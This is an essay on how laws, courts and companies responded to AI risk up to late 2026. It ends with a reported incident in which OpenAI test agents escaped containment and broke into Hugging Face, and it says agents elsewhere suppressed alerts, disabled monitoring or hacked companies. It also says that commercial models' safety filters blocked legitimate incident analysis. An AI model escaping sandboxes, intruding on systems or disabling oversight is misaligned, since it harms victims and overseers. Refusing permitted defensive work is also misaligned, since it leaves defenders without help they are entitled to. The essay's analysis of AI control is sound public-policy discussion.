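In September 1899 an electric taxi struck and killed Henry Bliss in New York, the first recorded pedestrian death caused by a car in the United States. States soon introduced speed limits and driving licences, but Congress did not provide for national vehicle safety standards until 67 years later, in 1966. Congress acted faster on aviation, passing a law in 1926 that required federal licences for pilots and safety checks for aircraft, 18 years after the first death of an aeroplane passenger in a crash.

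A government can move much faster after a disaster, as the United States did in regulating medicines. In the autumn of 1937, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans. By June 1938 Congress had required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Legislators had been arguing over a reform bill since 1933, so the deaths sped up a law already in progress.

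The normal delay between the first deaths and binding national rules therefore ranges from months to several decades. By this standard, governments have not been slow to regulate AI. The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 20 months after ChatGPT's release, although the European Commission had proposed it in 2021.

Narayanan and Kapoor judge whether a response is exceptional by asking whether it restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance through emergency powers. They treat this as a matter of degree. The first two tests need to be applied with care. The drug law of 1938 made every manufacturer, including the honest ones, prove safety in advance, yet few people now consider drug approval extraordinary.

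A compulsory halt to AI development would be exceptional, as would a treaty with inspections. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties as the strongest precedents because they combine legal obligations with independent verification. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, 25 years after the first atomic bombs, so the absence of an AI treaty in 2026 is weak evidence that there will never be one.

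### Lawsuits, subpoenas and postponed rules

American authorities have mostly treated AI companies as they treat makers of cars or toys. Early in 2026, Kentucky sued the company behind Character.AI for allegedly exposing children to harm. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes the suit as the first state action against an AI chatbot. Florida then became the first state to sue OpenAI, accusing it of hiding ChatGPT's risks from the public, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. By mid-November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

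The Federal Trade Commission has also relied on old powers. It confirmed in October that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices in almost any industry, so it did not need a new AI law.

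Voters have used another familiar tool, the local ballot, to oppose data centres. On 3 November they sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local measures across ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents complained mainly about electricity bills and water and air pollution. People have long raised such objections to power stations and factories, and the objections would apply equally to a data centre that did not run AI. The votes could slow the growth of computing power, but they are poor evidence that the public considers AI uniquely dangerous.

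The AI Act is more ambitious, because it sets requirements for high-risk uses before any particular system has caused harm. They were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, education and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI safety components in regulated products. Negotiators wanted the necessary technical standards to be ready first, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*.

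The amendments also tightened some rules. They gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). From 2 December 2026, they also ban AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Legislators acted quickly against a harm that was already widespread and delayed the more precautionary rules, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect of normal policymaking.

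The same delay fits the abnormal-technology view. The AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. If they are right, most of the high-risk rules will start to apply after AI has advanced beyond what they were written to handle. Both camps would predict slow, ordinary lawmaking, so the delay can't be used to judge whether such lawmaking is enough.

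### Who has asked for AI to slow down?

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published the best-known call for an exceptional response to AI, an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The leading companies did not pause. According to Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, safety fears have dominated public debate about AI at least once a year since then.

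But in 2026, many of the calls came from inside the companies. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They did not ask for an immediate halt. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and in August he told reporters that it was important to start building tools for coordination between laboratories and countries, according to Fortune (2026).

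Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, was blunter, writing in September, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the call, according to Millar (2026) in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*. Amodei also wanted more outside observers at the companies, according to Franzen (2026) in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Company leaders have rarely reacted to safety fears this way. General Motors, for example, responded in the 1960s by hiring private detectives to investigate Ralph Nader, the best-known critic of car safety.

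The companies' product releases did not visibly slow down. Anthropic released the record-breaking Claude Fable 5.2 eight weeks after Amodei's essay, and OpenAI roughly matched it about a week later. This is consistent with *Pacing the Frontier*, which had argued that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) argues that competition also pushes organisations to use AI before they can control it. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* had asked the US government for help, but in September President Trump described AI as a race, telling the United Nations that whoever wins at AI "wins".

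Some other proposals are less drastic than they sound. After the Hugging Face break-in, two members of Congress introduced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. This is closer to a safety requirement, like the one that cars have brakes, than to a ban.

Public Citizen and other nonprofits go much further in a lawsuit filed in San Francisco on 12 November. They want a court to block further development of the most advanced models at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They rely on California's ordinary law against unfair business practices. If they won, a state court would impose a halt that no legislature has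 voted for.

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and announced that Britain would seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", when it chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham's warning resembles those in *AI 2027*, but the compact could become a set of voluntary promises or the start of something like nuclear inspections.

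None of these proposals had produced a law, a court order or a binding agreement by early December 2026.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest exceptional measure a government has taken on AI was the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which was not meant to slow AI down. Anthropic had wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. The power to make this designation exists mainly to protect military systems from suppliers that an adversary could use to sabotage them.

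The designation is far from ordinary by Narayanan and Kapoor's tests. The executive acted alone, against a supplier that wanted limits on its product, because of what the supplier might do in future. In their reply to Thompson, they cite the designation as a concerning example of government control over AI.

Judges have disagreed about designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's parallel designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain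 Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The dispute gives the abnormal-technology view only limited support. It shows that the American government considers AI too important to let a supplier set conditions, but governments have treated ordinary industries that way too. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. The government also wanted fewer restrictions on AI, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that AI is about to escape human control. The designation better supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning that exceptional powers, once available, may be used for purposes that have little to do with safety.

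### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not intended them to do either.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. It contained the attack, reported it to the police and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, contacted the company to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. On 20 July, about a week after the attack peaked, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were behind it. OpenAI later conceded that some early signals could have triggered a faster response, as Forlini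 (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

OpenAI told the public on 21 July, one day after it found the evidence. Within days, executives at other AI companies were demanding the details, according to Fortune (2026), but OpenAI did not publish its full report until 26 August. It was released alongside an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI had requested that investigation and limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July.

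Air crash investigators do not depend on the airline's permission. A 1926 law made the US government responsible for investigating air accidents and publishing their causes. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators of AI incidents to have comparable access, including being able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

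California's later lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that voluntary disclosure can leave out most incidents, if the state's allegation is correct. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

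The agents did little direct damage. They accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models or applications. The consequences for OpenAI were larger. Besides pausing some training for two weeks, it put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and began rewriting its main safety document, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

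Within weeks of the break-in, fifteen states demanded an explanation from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena on 24 August. California sued on 16 November, four months after the break-in. It wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

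California is also seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the penalty would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it counted a million misled customers instead, the penalty would be $5 billion. Whether an old consumer law can deter an AI company therefore depends heavily on how a judge counts violations and on what else the court orders.

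### An accident absorbed, or a warning?

On one reading, the institutions worked without needing a treaty or emergency powers. The victim stopped the attack, the responsible company came forward within days of the first disclosure, and states used existing law to demand answers.

One detail from the response also supports the case for resilience over restriction. Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, but the models' safety filters blocked the work, so it had to run a freely downloadable model on its own machines. The restrictions hindered the defender, while OpenAI's agents were running without the usual safeguards. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models without the filters. But Hugging Face is an AI company with a skilled security team, and a school or small clinic might never have noticed the intrusion.

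The other reading is that the damage was small mostly by luck. One of the independent investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one before something worse. Anthropic found that its models had also breached real systems during testing, and Google announced in September that Gemini models had hacked three companies in May, according to Millar. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do. According to California's complaint, OpenAI also reported in October that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This threatens the thesis more directly than the break-in does, because control without alignment relies on people being able to see what the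 agents are doing.

In September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argued in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that known methods would have prevented the break-in and that OpenAI had not protected itself adequately. They want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do, and they propose pacing development through standards for how companies organise their oversight. They still expect companies to achieve more by spending extra money on control than on alignment.

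They also admit that they had been "too confident" that companies would take basic precautions, had paid too little attention to dangers that arise during development and testing, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a particular field such as cybersecurity. These concessions are significant because the essay describes a long causal chain in which most harms occur after deployment, whereas the agents at OpenAI caused harm before that chain began.

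Kapoor and Narayanan are somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour became public while agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks, because this gives society time to react. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on a biased sample, since people can only count the incidents they detect. OpenAI failed to notice the break-in for a week even though these agents were bad at hiding.

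The incident is consistent with the claim that control needs no scientific breakthrough. If ordinary precautions would have been enough, the company was at fault, and better rules could fix the problem. But Narayanan and Kapoor have since qualified the claim. In 2025 they wrote that controlling AI without solving alignment did not seem particularly hard. They now write that control is not a solved problem, and that people will keep control of more capable agents only if they invest enough in it. Both camps had agreed in their joint statement for Asterisk that developers should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and OpenAI's safeguards did not meet that standard.

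OpenAI has since tightened its security. If agents break out again at a company that has the known controls in place, negligence will no longer explain it, and the AI Futures Project's expectation that such controls fail as systems become more capable will be much more plausible.
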